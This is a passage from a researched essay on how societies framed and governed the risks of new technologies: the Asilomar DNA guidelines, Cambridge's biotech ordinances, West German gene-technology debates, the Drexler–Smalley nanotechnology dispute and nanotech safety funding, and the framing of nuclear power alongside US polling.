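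In June 1976 the NIH turned this scheme into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1, the loosest, to P4. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They applied only to NIH's own laboratories and the people it funded. Other federal agencies later adopted them (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but a private company with no federal money could ignore them.

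Once the containment levels existed, a committee judged an experiment by asking where the DNA came from, what the bacteria might do if they got out and how large the culture would be. The answers determined the level the laboratory had to meet. Nobody had to say what the experiment was for, so a project to make a medicine and a project to make a weapon would get the same level if their organisms were equally dangerous. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) cites the political scientist Herbert Gottweis, who argued that this system could absorb much criticism about safety while leaving molecular biologists in charge. The NIH committee that drafted the rules consisted mostly of biomedical researchers. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) lists a professor of government and a bioethicist among the members the committee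 added in 1976.

### What fell outside the question

Americans had been arguing about the redesign of human beings for more than a decade. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) traces that argument to the geneticist Hermann Muller and the molecular biologist Joshua Lederberg, Nobel laureates who wrote publicly about cloning people and altering their genes. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale proposed a national commission on the ethical and social questions. Lederberg and another laureate, Arthur Kornberg, testified against political control of biology. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, disagreed, telling a congressional panel in 1971 that human cloning was too important to leave to scientists and doctors.

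Shortly before the Asilomar meeting, Kenneth Quade, a member of the public from Wisconsin, wrote to Berg about these warnings and asked him to confirm or deny that laboratories might produce human life entirely outside the body by 1980. Berg replied that such matters were "not the subject of the conference". In Brandt's account, Asilomar replaced a moral argument about the future of humanity with a technical one about laboratory hazards.

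The debate also left out biological weapons because a recent international convention seemed to have dealt with them, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025). But the Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

The meeting also did not debate commercial use, although company scientists attended. The summary statement mentions industry, medicine and agriculture only as a source of possible problems "in the longer term". Stanford had filed a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before the meeting, and its inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the July letter. Cobb writes that Berg was horrified when he found out, and that if the patent had become public then, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting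 rich. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Commerce came up again at the NIH the following year, when its director reviewed who should own such inventions in NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977).

The omissions probably have different causes. Self-interest would explain the silence on commerce, since people at the meeting stood to gain or lose from discussing it. They seem to have left out weapons because they thought a treaty had settled the matter. Human genetic engineering is the omission that framing explains best, because critics had raised it loudly and no one yet had a product to protect. But scientists did have an interest in their own independence, and a conference on the future of humanity would have brought politicians in. Cobb says that many at Asilomar accepted rules because they feared harsher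 ones from Washington.

### Was the small question a mistake?

According to Yi, several critics found the conference too technocratic, including Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who wrote an early history of the controversy. They object that experts on bacteria decided which concerns counted as risks, and so excluded people whom the technology might affect in other ways. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), J. Benjamin Hurlbut argues that the lasting harm is political. In his account, scientists learned from Asilomar to govern themselves and present the result to the public, which protected their autonomy for a while but eventually produced "reactive distrust".

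Brandt reports that Susan Wright, a historian of science, found that officials progressively weakened the guidelines after 1975, turning a policy of prevention into one of "dismantling controls". The Asilomar statement had said that protection should be strictest at first and change as knowledge improved, so the relaxation doesn't by itself prove bad faith. But the people who judged when the danger had shrunk were mostly those who wanted to do the experiments. The rules also came under commercial pressure while they were still strict. Yi notes that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, breached them in the race to clone insulin.

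The best defence of the 1975 meeting's narrow question is the difficulty a later meeting had in agreeing on broader ones. In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology, including weapons, artificial cells, AI and the rights of Indigenous peoples. Cobb, who took part, says it soon became clear that they could not agree on a statement for each theme. Instead, they published 27 separate appeals, each needing support from only a tenth of those present. Cobb writes that the 1975 meeting "had one limited aim, which could be attained by a vote". Despite its broader agenda, the 2025 meeting, like the 1975 one, held no debate on human genetic engineering.

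The comparison makes 1975 look slightly better than it should, because researchers then wanted to lift a moratorium and get back to work, which gave them a reason to reach agreement that those in 2025 lacked. Still, it seems very unlikely that a meeting on cloning, patents and Soviet laboratories would have produced a safety code in four days, and a code was urgently needed if any of the early fears were right.

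The Asilomar organisers could have said that someone else ought to take up the questions they left out, since their own solution would not have covered them. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, argues that the Asilomar ban succeeded because of a two-step containment strategy, and that nobody can transfer this strategy to human genome editing. Airlocks and weak bacteria protect people from accidents, but they don't help anyone decide about a change that doctors or parents intend to make.

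### A city finds a question it can ask

The left-wing group Science for the People, in Boston, had told the Asilomar participants in an open letter that the public must share in such decisions. It got a chance to press the point in 1976, when Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard announced a public meeting in the small advertisements of a local paper. Scheffler found that the notice described renovating space for work on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" and did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. But some Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory and invited a city councillor to hear their colleagues argue about it. In June, a weekly newspaper put the dispute on its cover.

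The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, knew little about molecular biology but had much experience fighting Harvard, whose central lawn he had once proposed paving over for parking. He asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and talked about sewers that overflowed into the river where he had fished as a boy. Science for the People warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a children's day-care centre.

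These details mattered legally. Massachusetts cities had no say over national research policy, but they had long had the power to stop anything that might injure public health, so the council could act once the laboratory became a possible source of sickness in the neighbourhood. This is the change of venue that Baumgartner and Jones described, and opponents of data centres now look to local powers in much the same way.

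On 7 July 1976 the Cambridge city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time, says the moratorium covered experiments at levels P3 and P4. Scheffler describes it as a halt to all recombinant DNA work, but the narrower version fits the city's own papers better. In those papers, the city asked a new review board to consider whether P3 research "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City". The members the city listed included a structural engineer, a former councillor, a doctor and a public health nurse. Krimsky was also on the board.

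The board heard from at least 35 people over 75 hours and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than those of the NIH. The council made almost all of the board's recommendations law in February, again unanimously. Cambridge banned P4 work, required specially weakened bacteria for P3 experiments, and created a permanent committee to oversee the laboratories. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city also required safety training and seats for laboratory technicians on the universities' biohazard committees.

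Biologists took this seriously. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, complained to MIT's provost that the ordinance forbade experiments that he wanted to do and that the NIH allowed. The board pointed out that its members had no research money to lose, so they did not feel the sympathy for anxious colleagues that might sway a panel of scientists.

Yet the citizens' board left out nearly as much as Asilomar had. It declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge". It had little choice, because the council had obtained its authority by calling the matter public health, and public health powers cover drains, exhaust pipes and sick technicians but not patents or human cloning. Cambridge did bring the neighbours back into the debate, and it showed that ordinary residents could understand the evidence well enough to set conditions.

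### Why companies came to want the rules

Local regulators eventually took up one of the omitted subjects. The NIH guidelines did not bind private firms, but a city ordinance could. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that when Biogen proposed to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1980, the city council revived its dormant review board and asked it to study manufacturing.

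Biogen wanted to be in Cambridge, even though it had spread its laboratories across several countries to avoid depending on any one government. Its scientific advisers wanted to be near MIT and Harvard, and the neighbouring cities were less predictable. In an internal document that Scheffler quotes, the company preferred Cambridge because "the battle […] has been fought", while "there is uncertainty in surrounding communities". In the negotiations Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it resisted an annual review of its permit because the city might then shut a plant that had cost millions. It got an annual inspection instead, and in April 1981 the council passed the revised ordinance 8–1, with Vellucci opposed.

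The lack of rules caused trouble for a second firm, the Genetics Institute. It first chose neighbouring Somerville, which had none. Two hundred residents attended a meeting, and one city official used the scientists' earlier caution against them, asking how people in Somerville should feel about work that had frightened experts five years before. The company gave up on the site and went to Boston, where a neighbourhood already angry about a hospital power station demanded regulation before the company could settle in. In 1982 the company moved to Cambridge.

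Banks and landlords began asking the Cambridge committee for proof that it had approved a firm. A biotechnology laboratory costs far more than an office and is hard to convert to another use, so a bank that finances one wants to know that protesters will not close it. By the 1990s the industry's association was offering towns a model ordinance based on the Cambridge one. In 2009 it began rating communities from bronze to platinum, and the surest way to earn platinum was to copy Cambridge's rules. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA.

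Scheffler concludes that regulation helped the industry to settle there. The firms' letters and the bankers' requests are good evidence that companies valued predictable rules. They don't show that the rules created the cluster, because MIT and Harvard would have drawn firms to the area anyway, and California built a large biotechnology industry under looser rules. Predictability mattered most where the public was already suspicious, since a firm would have had less need of a certificate in a city where nobody objected.

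Neighbours first asked for the ordinances because they feared the bacteria, but companies later asked for them because they worried about how the neighbours would react. The ordinances kept the language of public health throughout.

### West Germany asks about human beings

The same technique led to a different argument in West Germany. German philosophers, theologians and biologists had read Muller and Lederberg in the 1960s with horror. *Menschenzüchtung* ("human breeding"), a widely discussed 1969 book edited by the sociologist Friedrich Wagner, compared the Americans' plans to Nazi eugenics. The comparison was unfair to Muller, who had publicly opposed Nazi race doctrine in the 1930s, but it set the terms in which many Germans later discussed genetic engineering.

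At first those terms had little effect on the rules. Between 1975 and 1978 German experts and officials negotiated laboratory guidelines much like the American ones, mostly behind closed doors. In 1977 the research minister, Hans Matthöfer, regretted that his country had no equivalent of Science for the People. His ministry later tried to pass a law on genetic research, but the main research organisations resisted and it failed in 1980.

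By then the public debate had changed. In 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Many Germans now saw the manipulation of human embryos as a practical possibility. Churches, trade unions, feminists and environmentalists joined the debate and treated recombinant DNA, embryo research and cloning as one subject. In 1984 the West German parliament set up a commission to study the social and economic effects of gene technology as well as its hazards. The commission thus took up questions that Berg had set aside in a handwritten note.

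Molecular biologists protested that their bacteria had nothing to do with cloned humans. Peter Starlinger, a geneticist who also campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted to separate risks that people could state clearly and test from "science fiction–like" ones. His distinction is useful because experiments can show whether a bacterium survives in a sewer but not whether people ought to design their children. But it sorts questions by whether science can answer them, not by whether they matter. Brandt also notes the irony that the visions scientists now dismissed as science fiction had originally come from scientists.

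Sheila Jasanoff, comparing the two countries, attributed the intensity of the German debate to "a particular reservoir of national memories, experiences, and political activism". Brandt agrees that these memories mattered but disputes the usual view that Germans came late to the subject, since they had been debating its ethics for years. Either way, the comparison makes it hard to argue that the technology itself dictated the American agenda. But it cannot isolate the effect of the frame, because Germany also had a recent history of state eugenics and a strong anti-nuclear movement, and both might have widened the debate however the issue was framed.

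### Agreement without a change of mind

In Cambridge, the opposing sides first converged in the terms they used. The city council defined its moratorium by the NIH's P3 and P4 containment levels, and its ordinance was based on the federal guidelines. Critics who had never accepted that containment was the only issue were soon arguing about how much containment was needed.

They also converged on policy, for largely unrelated reasons. Vellucci voted for the research in February 1977 and against Biogen in 1981. By 1982 he wanted the tax revenue and jobs that biotechnology could bring to a city that had lost its factories. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that Vellucci told him privately before a hearing, "I'm going to roast you", and then said he wanted the company there.

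Beliefs changed much less, and they did not always converge. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who had opposed the work, praised the review board's "sober judgement" in January 1977, as The Harvard Crimson reported. Two months later he belonged to a new coalition that still argued for a worldwide ban on genetic engineering. Watson, by contrast, had signed the 1974 letter, but he heckled at Asilomar that nobody could even measure the risks, and by 1976 he was asking whether the dangers were imaginary. Many biologists did come to think the experiments were safer than they had feared, but that view did not spread far beyond the profession.

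The national dispute over academic research had largely ended by the early 1980s, but one mistake could reopen it locally. In May 1982 Biogen applied to expand its Cambridge operations, and no residents came to object, which the chair of the city's biohazards committee called the biggest news of the hearing. On 4 June a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the organism was harmless, but city officials still questioned its president as he took water samples from the sewers.

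## Why was one fear about nanotechnology studied and another dropped?

American politicians had the disputes over genetic engineering in mind when they took up nanotechnology, the design of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. In May 2003 Representative Mike Honda told the House that the country had missed its chance to think early about the social effects of molecular genetics (Congressional Record, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, 2003). The bill before the House would establish in law the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme that President Clinton had created and President Bush had kept.

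People had two main fears about nanotechnology. One was that machines might copy themselves without limit, and the other was that manufactured particles might poison people who breathed or swallowed them. Within a few years federal agencies were funding a growing body of research on the particles, but there was no comparable programme for studying the machines.

### Grey goo and small particles

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined "molecular assemblers" that would put reactive molecules together with atomic precision. They could build almost anything cheaply and without pollution, including copies of themselves. Drexler supposed that each copy took 1,000 seconds. At that rate, one machine would double 36 times in ten hours to become more than 68 billion, and within two days the machines would outweigh the Earth if they didn't run out of material first.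 "Grey goo" is the nickname for what would be left if escaped replicators consumed the living world. Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a much larger audience in *Wired* in April 2000, and argued that researchers should give up the most dangerous lines of work.

The fear about particles doesn't depend on anyone inventing a new kind of machine. Cutting a one-centimetre cube into cubes ten nanometres wide increases its total surface area from six square centimetres to 600 square metres. Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, so a substance that is harmless in a lump may be harmful as a very fine powder. Small particles can also reach parts of the body that larger ones can't. By early 2004, as The New Atlantis noted, companies were already using simple nanotechnology in sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers.

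### Two enthusiasts fall out

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon and had campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme. In 2001 Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 and, when no answer came, wrote a second letter complaining that Smalley's words had been "remarkably effective in changing how this issue is perceived" (quoted in Salon, 2003). The trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* then printed an exchange of four letters, introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

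Smalley originally objected that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom near a reaction. Since the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit and would stick to whatever they moved. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. His devices would carry whole molecules to the right place and let them react. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, which build molecules in living cells, also work without fingers.

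Smalley took up the comparison, writing that an assembler that used something like an enzyme would have to work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler said he instead had in mind a dry factory with conveyors and positioning arms, which would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were meant to meet. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong product, and that very few reactions would work this way.

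Neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that could settle their debate. In *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, the philosopher Otávio Bueno finds that they disagreed about the field's goals and methods and about what an assembler was, which would explain why each kept answering questions the other hadn't asked.

In his last letter, Smalley turned from chemistry to public fear. He had read essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom thought self-replicating robots were possible, and most of them were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler suspected the objection came from a different worry, that talk of danger would cost the field its funding. But he also thought the risk of abuse made vigorous American research imperative, and he compared failing to develop the technology to unilateral disarmament. Some AI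 companies now similarly warn of AI's dangers while racing to develop it.

### What Congress took out

At a House Science Committee hearing, Christine Peterson, who had co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, suggested that technical experts study what nanotechnology could achieve. The committee's version of the bill, U.S. Congress' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), ordered such a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's name for building with assemblers. Reviewers were to seek a consensus on whether the technology was feasible and, if so, to estimate when it might arrive and recommend a research agenda.

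The final law, U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), omits that study and instead calls for one on whether "molecular self-assembly" is feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as water molecules do when water freezes. Manufacturers already relied on it, so The New Atlantis complained that Congress had replaced an open question with one whose answer was known.

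The magazine also reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, had admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to get the study removed. The group's president ridiculed the idea that "some devious cabal" was responsible. The wording changed between the two texts, but they don't show who changed it, and the account of the lobbying comes from a magazine that sympathised with Drexler.

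Congress kept some topics that sounded like science fiction, however. The same law ordered a study of responsible development covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. It also told the programme to consider artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Congress had dropped the study of whether anyone could build self-replicating machines, but it still asked for advice on safeguards against them.

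The National Research Council's reviewers partly corrected this in *A Matter of Size* (2006). They found self-assembly "certainly feasible" for making materials, then chose to address the broader question as well. They concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing might become, and recommended funding experiments that would link the theory to something people could build and test.

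The National Research Council narrowed the scope of its safety work, writing in its summary that its analysis of responsible development "focused on current EHS research", meaning research on the environmental, health and safety effects of nanotechnology. The summary discusses nanomaterials at some length but never mentions self-replicating machines, although the law had listed them first.

### Who belonged to the field

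Sarah Kaplan, who had watched the managers at CommCorp, and the historian Joanna Radin later studied the exchange of letters. In *Bounding an emerging technology* (2011), they treat it as boundary work, the effort to establish what counts as proper science and who may speak for it. If assemblers are chemically impossible, Drexler no longer counts as a founder of nanotechnology and warnings about assemblers fall outside the field, while toxicologists who study real particles can stay inside it. An abstract of Kaplan's talk, listed as *Bounding Nanotechnology* in MERLOT's online library of teaching materials, includes the nature of the technology's risks among the things that people had to negotiate.

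Drexler had already lost control of the word "nanotechnology". In his first letter he said that he had introduced it in the 1980s and had since renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing", because other people now used the old name for all sorts of work. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, the physicist Richard Jones (2011) doubts that nanotechnology was a new scientific field at all. If he is right, the name mattered a good deal, because it held together chemists, physicists and engineers who shared a source of funds.

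Kaplan and Radin also argue that the magazine's editors reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed views by presenting the two men as point and counterpoint. The format excluded the view that assemblers were unlikely but worth a cheap review, which is roughly what the National Research Council eventually concluded.

The exchange is better evidence of how people separated the two fears than of when they began to do so. The magazine published it on 1 December 2003 and the law took effect two days later, so the letters came too late to affect the law's wording. Politicians were already separating the fears in May, when Representative Ralph Hall told the House that some concerns seemed to belong to "the realm of science fiction", while the effects of tiny particles on health were "very real issues". Smalley's 2001 article had been in print for almost two years by then.

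### Was grey goo simply implausible?

A simpler explanation is that officials dropped a bad idea. Nobody had built an assembler, and nobody built a general-purpose one in the two decades after the exchange. The National Research Council pointed out that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. Toxicologists could put particles into laboratory animals straight away but had no way to test a machine nobody had built, so even a funder who took Drexler seriously might have spent the money on particles.

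Drexler, who had described the grey goo scenario, came to think such an accident was less likely. In 2003 he described factories with no roaming, replicating robots, and in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* that nobody would need to build a machine capable of runaway replication.

This explains the lack of a research programme quite well, but not the missing study. If assemblers were obviously impossible, a panel of experts could easily have said so, and Smalley's side would have gained. When a panel did examine the question, it declined to call assemblers impossible. It reported that most scientists and engineers in the field thought it too early to predict what such systems could do. It also noted that a protein complex in photosynthesis works outside a watery environment, which counts against Smalley's argument that enzyme-like tools would need water.

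The rejection of grey goo also led people to neglect a more sober concern. Drexler worried about deliberate abuse, including by hostile states, and that risk doesn't depend on an accident with runaway machines. People who had learned to ridicule grey goo had little reason to study nanotechnology weapons. Grey goo was probably neglected mostly because it was implausible. Framing seems to explain why the programme's supporters preferred not to check whether it was plausible, and why the security question was neglected too.

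Commercial interests only partly explain which fear was studied. The trade group had a reason to keep the field from being associated with doomsday stories, but toxicity threatened products already on sale. An industry with full control of the agenda would have suppressed the concern about toxicity first.

### A small budget for the respectable fear

Official acceptance brought little money at first. According to the American Institute of Physics's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003), Representative Chris Bell proposed amendments that would have specified research on toxicity and energy, but they failed, and the House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19. In the final law, Congress authorised $809.8 million for five agencies in 2005, of which $5.5 million, or 0.7 per cent, was for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Other agencies also studied safety, so the EPA's share was not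 the whole safety budget.

Federal agencies counted $37.7 million of their 2006 nanotechnology research spending as research on environmental, health and safety risks, about 3 per cent of the $1.3 billion total. In a 2008 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that 22 of the 119 projects, with roughly a fifth of the money, were not mainly about such risks. Without them, the share falls to a little over 2 per cent. Andrew Maynard, of the Woodrow Wilson Center's Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, applied a stricter test in *A Research Strategy for Addressing Risk* (2006) and counted only work highly relevant to risk. He estimated that the government had spent about $11 million on it in 2005, or around 1 per cent of that year's total.

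The state of the evidence is a better guide to whether safety research was neglected than its small share of the budget, since a toxicity study may cost far less than a laboratory for making chips. In 2006, when companies were already selling the products, the National Research Council called the safety data inconclusive, blamed a shortage of well-controlled experiments and asked for more research. The programme's budget reports put the safety share at roughly 5 per cent by the early 2010s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology*, Congress appropriated about $21.8 billion for the programme up to 2016.

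### Why the public did not divide

Hall warned the House that public distrust had already damaged nuclear power and genetically modified food. *Narratives for Nanotech* (2004) likewise used earlier controversies to gauge how Americans might react. Many people in the field hoped that familiarity would help, because polls found that the few who knew about nanotechnology tended to like it.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues (2009) tested that hope in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*. They randomly assigned more than 1,800 American adults to two groups. One group learned almost nothing about the technology. The other read two short paragraphs of equal length, one on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks. Everyone then judged whether the risks outweighed the benefits. The researchers had also measured participants' values, asking how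 far they accepted social hierarchy and whether they put individual freedom or collective welfare first.

People with opposed values gave similar answers when they had not read the balanced paragraphs. Reading them made hierarchical individualists more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks, and egalitarians who favoured collective welfare more likely to think the reverse. The earlier polls probably misled people because those who read about technology are the ones who already like it.

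Because participants were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to conclude that the paragraphs caused the split. But participants read them once and answered immediately, so the experiment didn't measure whether the difference lasted. It also gave everyone information that most Americans never sought out. The result therefore suggests only that a public conflict was possible.

A conflict of that kind usually needs politicians or campaigners to tell people which side is theirs, and few did so here. Presidents of both parties backed the programme, and almost the whole House voted for it. Some activists called for a moratorium and Prince Charles expressed concern, but no well-known disaster followed to draw public attention to their warnings. The law also provided for citizens' panels and other public discussions, which may have helped a little, but it is hard to credit them with calming the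 public when it was barely paying attention. Opponents also lacked an obvious target, since the word "nanotechnology" covered trousers, computer chips and cancer drugs.

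## Did the disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified crops ever settle?

Unlike critics of nanotechnology, opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops had obvious targets. They could occupy a reactor site or refuse to buy a food. Both disputes have run for decades, and policy has recently moved in favour of both technologies. American support for nuclear power is close to its highest level in Gallup polls since 1994, and in June 2026 the European Union relaxed its rules for some gene-edited plants. But many of the groups that fought these technologies still oppose them.

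### Seven descriptions of a reactor

The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani (1989) traced how American media had described nuclear power since 1945. They examined television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns, focusing on periods when an event had prompted a burst of commentary. They sorted the coverage into "packages", each made up of a frame and the metaphors, slogans and pictures that call it to mind. A cartoonist can therefore evoke a whole argument by drawing a cooling tower.

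| Package | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Progress | Nuclear power is a step forward that society should not refuse |
| Energy independence | It frees the country from foreign oil |
| Soft paths | Renewable energy and thrift suit a better way of life |
| Public accountability | The companies hide dangers and answer to nobody |
| Not cost-effective | It is a bad investment |
| Runaway | People have started something they can no longer control |
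| Devil's bargain | It brings real benefits now and a terrible price later |

The progress and runaway packages resemble the accelerationist and cautionary narratives about AI, and the public accountability package is close to the present-harms narrative. But a package doesn't commit anyone to one side. Nisbet (2009) points out in *Communicating Climate Change* that people can argue for or against a technology within the same frame, and both sides have used arguments about cost.

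Until about 1970, the framing of nuclear power as progress had almost no competition. Presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon promoted nuclear power as a way to bring growth at home and win allies abroad. When some of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, the national media hardly covered it. Gamson and Modigliani thought this was because journalists had no other way of framing nuclear power that would have made the accident a story about its dangers.

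By the time of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, critics of nuclear power had several arguments against it. Nisbet describes how consumer advocates had begun to call the industry a "powerful special interest", while environmentalists argued for solar and wind power and the Union of Concerned Scientists criticized the cost of nuclear power. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened earlier that month. *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare", and reporters looked for faults at other plants. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, few reporters compared it with the safety record of American reactors.

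The contrast between 1966 and 1979 is good evidence that the available frames affect how people interpret an accident. The comparison is imperfect, because Three Mile Island went on for days and many thousands of people fled their homes.

Gamson and Modigliani thought the arrival of rival packages helped explain why support for nuclear power had started falling before Three Mile Island, though they did not claim that the coverage dictated public opinion. De Kirby and Nordhaus, who support nuclear power, review fifty years of research in *Nuclear Cognition* and also date the start of the decline to 1977–78. Until then, surveys consistently found 70 to 80 per cent of Americans in favour. By the mid-to-late 1980s, some found fewer than 40 per cent. The accidents therefore can't have started the decline, though they probably deepened it.

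A study of the mass media can find only what editors chose to print. In *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, Olds studied 34 years of the opponents' own rhetoric and concluded that it extended beyond what the media reported. Some of the apparent agreement of the 1950s may therefore reflect whom journalists listened to.

### Image, venue and money

Baumgartner and Jones used nuclear power to show how a policy can stay fixed for years and then collapse. After World War II, a small group ran American nuclear power policy: the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors; a joint committee of Congress that supported the commission; and the companies that built the plants. The technology's good image gave outsiders little reason to interfere, and while they stayed away, few people with any authority said anything to damage that image.

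In the late 1960s experts began to disagree publicly about nuclear safety, and local opponents of nuclear plants learned to use licensing hearings. Baumgartner and Jones classified magazine article titles by tone and found that coverage had turned negative well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The negative coverage gave other congressional committees, courts and state governments a reason to get involved. Their hearings gave critics a chance to speak, which produced more bad publicity and drew in more officials. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy three years later.

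States that wanted to stop reactors needed a reason other than radiation safety, which federal law leaves to the federal government. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of the waste. The state defended the law as protection against uneconomic plants, and the Supreme Court accepted that argument in 1983. Cambridge had used its public health powers in much the same way.

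The main rival explanation is financial. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975. Coverage had already been getting worse for several years by 1973, and utilities had kept ordering. The oil shock came between those two years, and demand for electricity grew much more slowly afterwards. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, later wrote that "the present nuclear era is drawing to a close". The cover of its report showed a reactor in Washington State on which work had stopped at 60 per cent complete, after $2.1 billion had been spent.

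Opponents added to these costs by going to court and winning stricter rules, so the effects of framing and cost are hard to separate. The timing still suggests that cost stopped the orders. The bad image may have mattered more afterwards, when it discouraged politicians from helping the industry recover.

Jasanoff and Kim describe how the United States and South Korea responded differently to the same nuclear accidents, in keeping with each country's sociotechnical imaginary. American officials tightened regulation after Three Mile Island, while South Korean officials, who saw nuclear power as "atoms for development", kept building reactors after both that accident and Chernobyl. A protest movement grew after South Korea became democratic in the late 1980s. It fought hard over where to put nuclear waste but did not overturn the belief that reactors served the nation.

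South Korea also had almost no oil, and its government was authoritarian during its first nuclear building programme. Its construction costs were much lower than those in the United States, as de Kirby and Nordhaus note. Public opinion in the two countries differed less than the two states did. In a 2005 survey of 18 countries, South Koreans were the most favourable to nuclear power and Americans came second. The official vision was open to challenge even in South Korea, where President Moon Jae-in promised in 2017 to phase nuclear power out. His successor dropped the plan in 2022.

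### What Americans now tell pollsters

Gallup first asked Americans in 1994 whether they favoured nuclear energy as a source of electricity, and 57 per cent did. They were evenly divided in 2001. Support reached 62 per cent in 2010, and 2016 was the only year in which a majority was opposed. Opinion was evenly split again in 2019, with 49 per cent on each side. In Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, from March 2025, 61 per cent were in favour.

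Other questions produce quite different numbers. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 46 per cent said the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power. Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2026) found 77 per cent in favour of nuclear energy. The wording was almost the same as Gallup's, but the sample came from an online panel, and the answers for and against add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for people without an opinion. The highest figure is in *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), by ecoAmerica, a group that campaigns on climate change. Its question also mentioned wind and solar power, so some people may have been approving of those.

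| Survey | Question | Latest result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Favour nuclear energy? | 61% yes, 35% no | 57% yes in 1994 |
| Gallup, 2026 | More emphasis on nuclear power? | 46% yes | 32% yes in 2019 |
| Gallup, 2026 | Favour a plant in your area? | 45% yes, 53% no | 34% yes, 63% no in 2001 |
| Bisconti, 2026 | Favour nuclear energy? | 77% yes, 23% no | About half yes in 1983 |
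| ecoAmerica, 2026 | Important to use nuclear with wind and solar for affordable electricity? | 81% yes | None comparable |

Support for nuclear power has risen in every survey series that has an earlier figure for comparison, so the revival is real. But the opinions behind it are weak. In Bisconti's survey, only 14 per cent felt very well informed, and most respondents were only "somewhat" for or against. De Kirby and Nordhaus cite a survey in which nearly a fifth of those who said they opposed nuclear energy later said they wanted the country to rely on it more.

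Climate change gave environmentalists a reason to reconsider nuclear power, because reactors emit no carbon dioxide while they run. The argument seems to have reached advocates and politicians more than the public. When de Kirby and Nordhaus wrote, the Americans most worried about the climate were the least likely to support nuclear power, and in one survey more than half thought it contributed to climate change. In 2026 only 44 per cent of Bisconti's respondents strongly associated nuclear power with clean air.

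Worry about energy supplies fits the figures better. Gallup observed in 2023 that Americans have generally been more open to nuclear power when oil was expensive. Support was lowest in 2016, when petrol was cheap. In Bisconti's polling, 44 per cent of people who called energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else.

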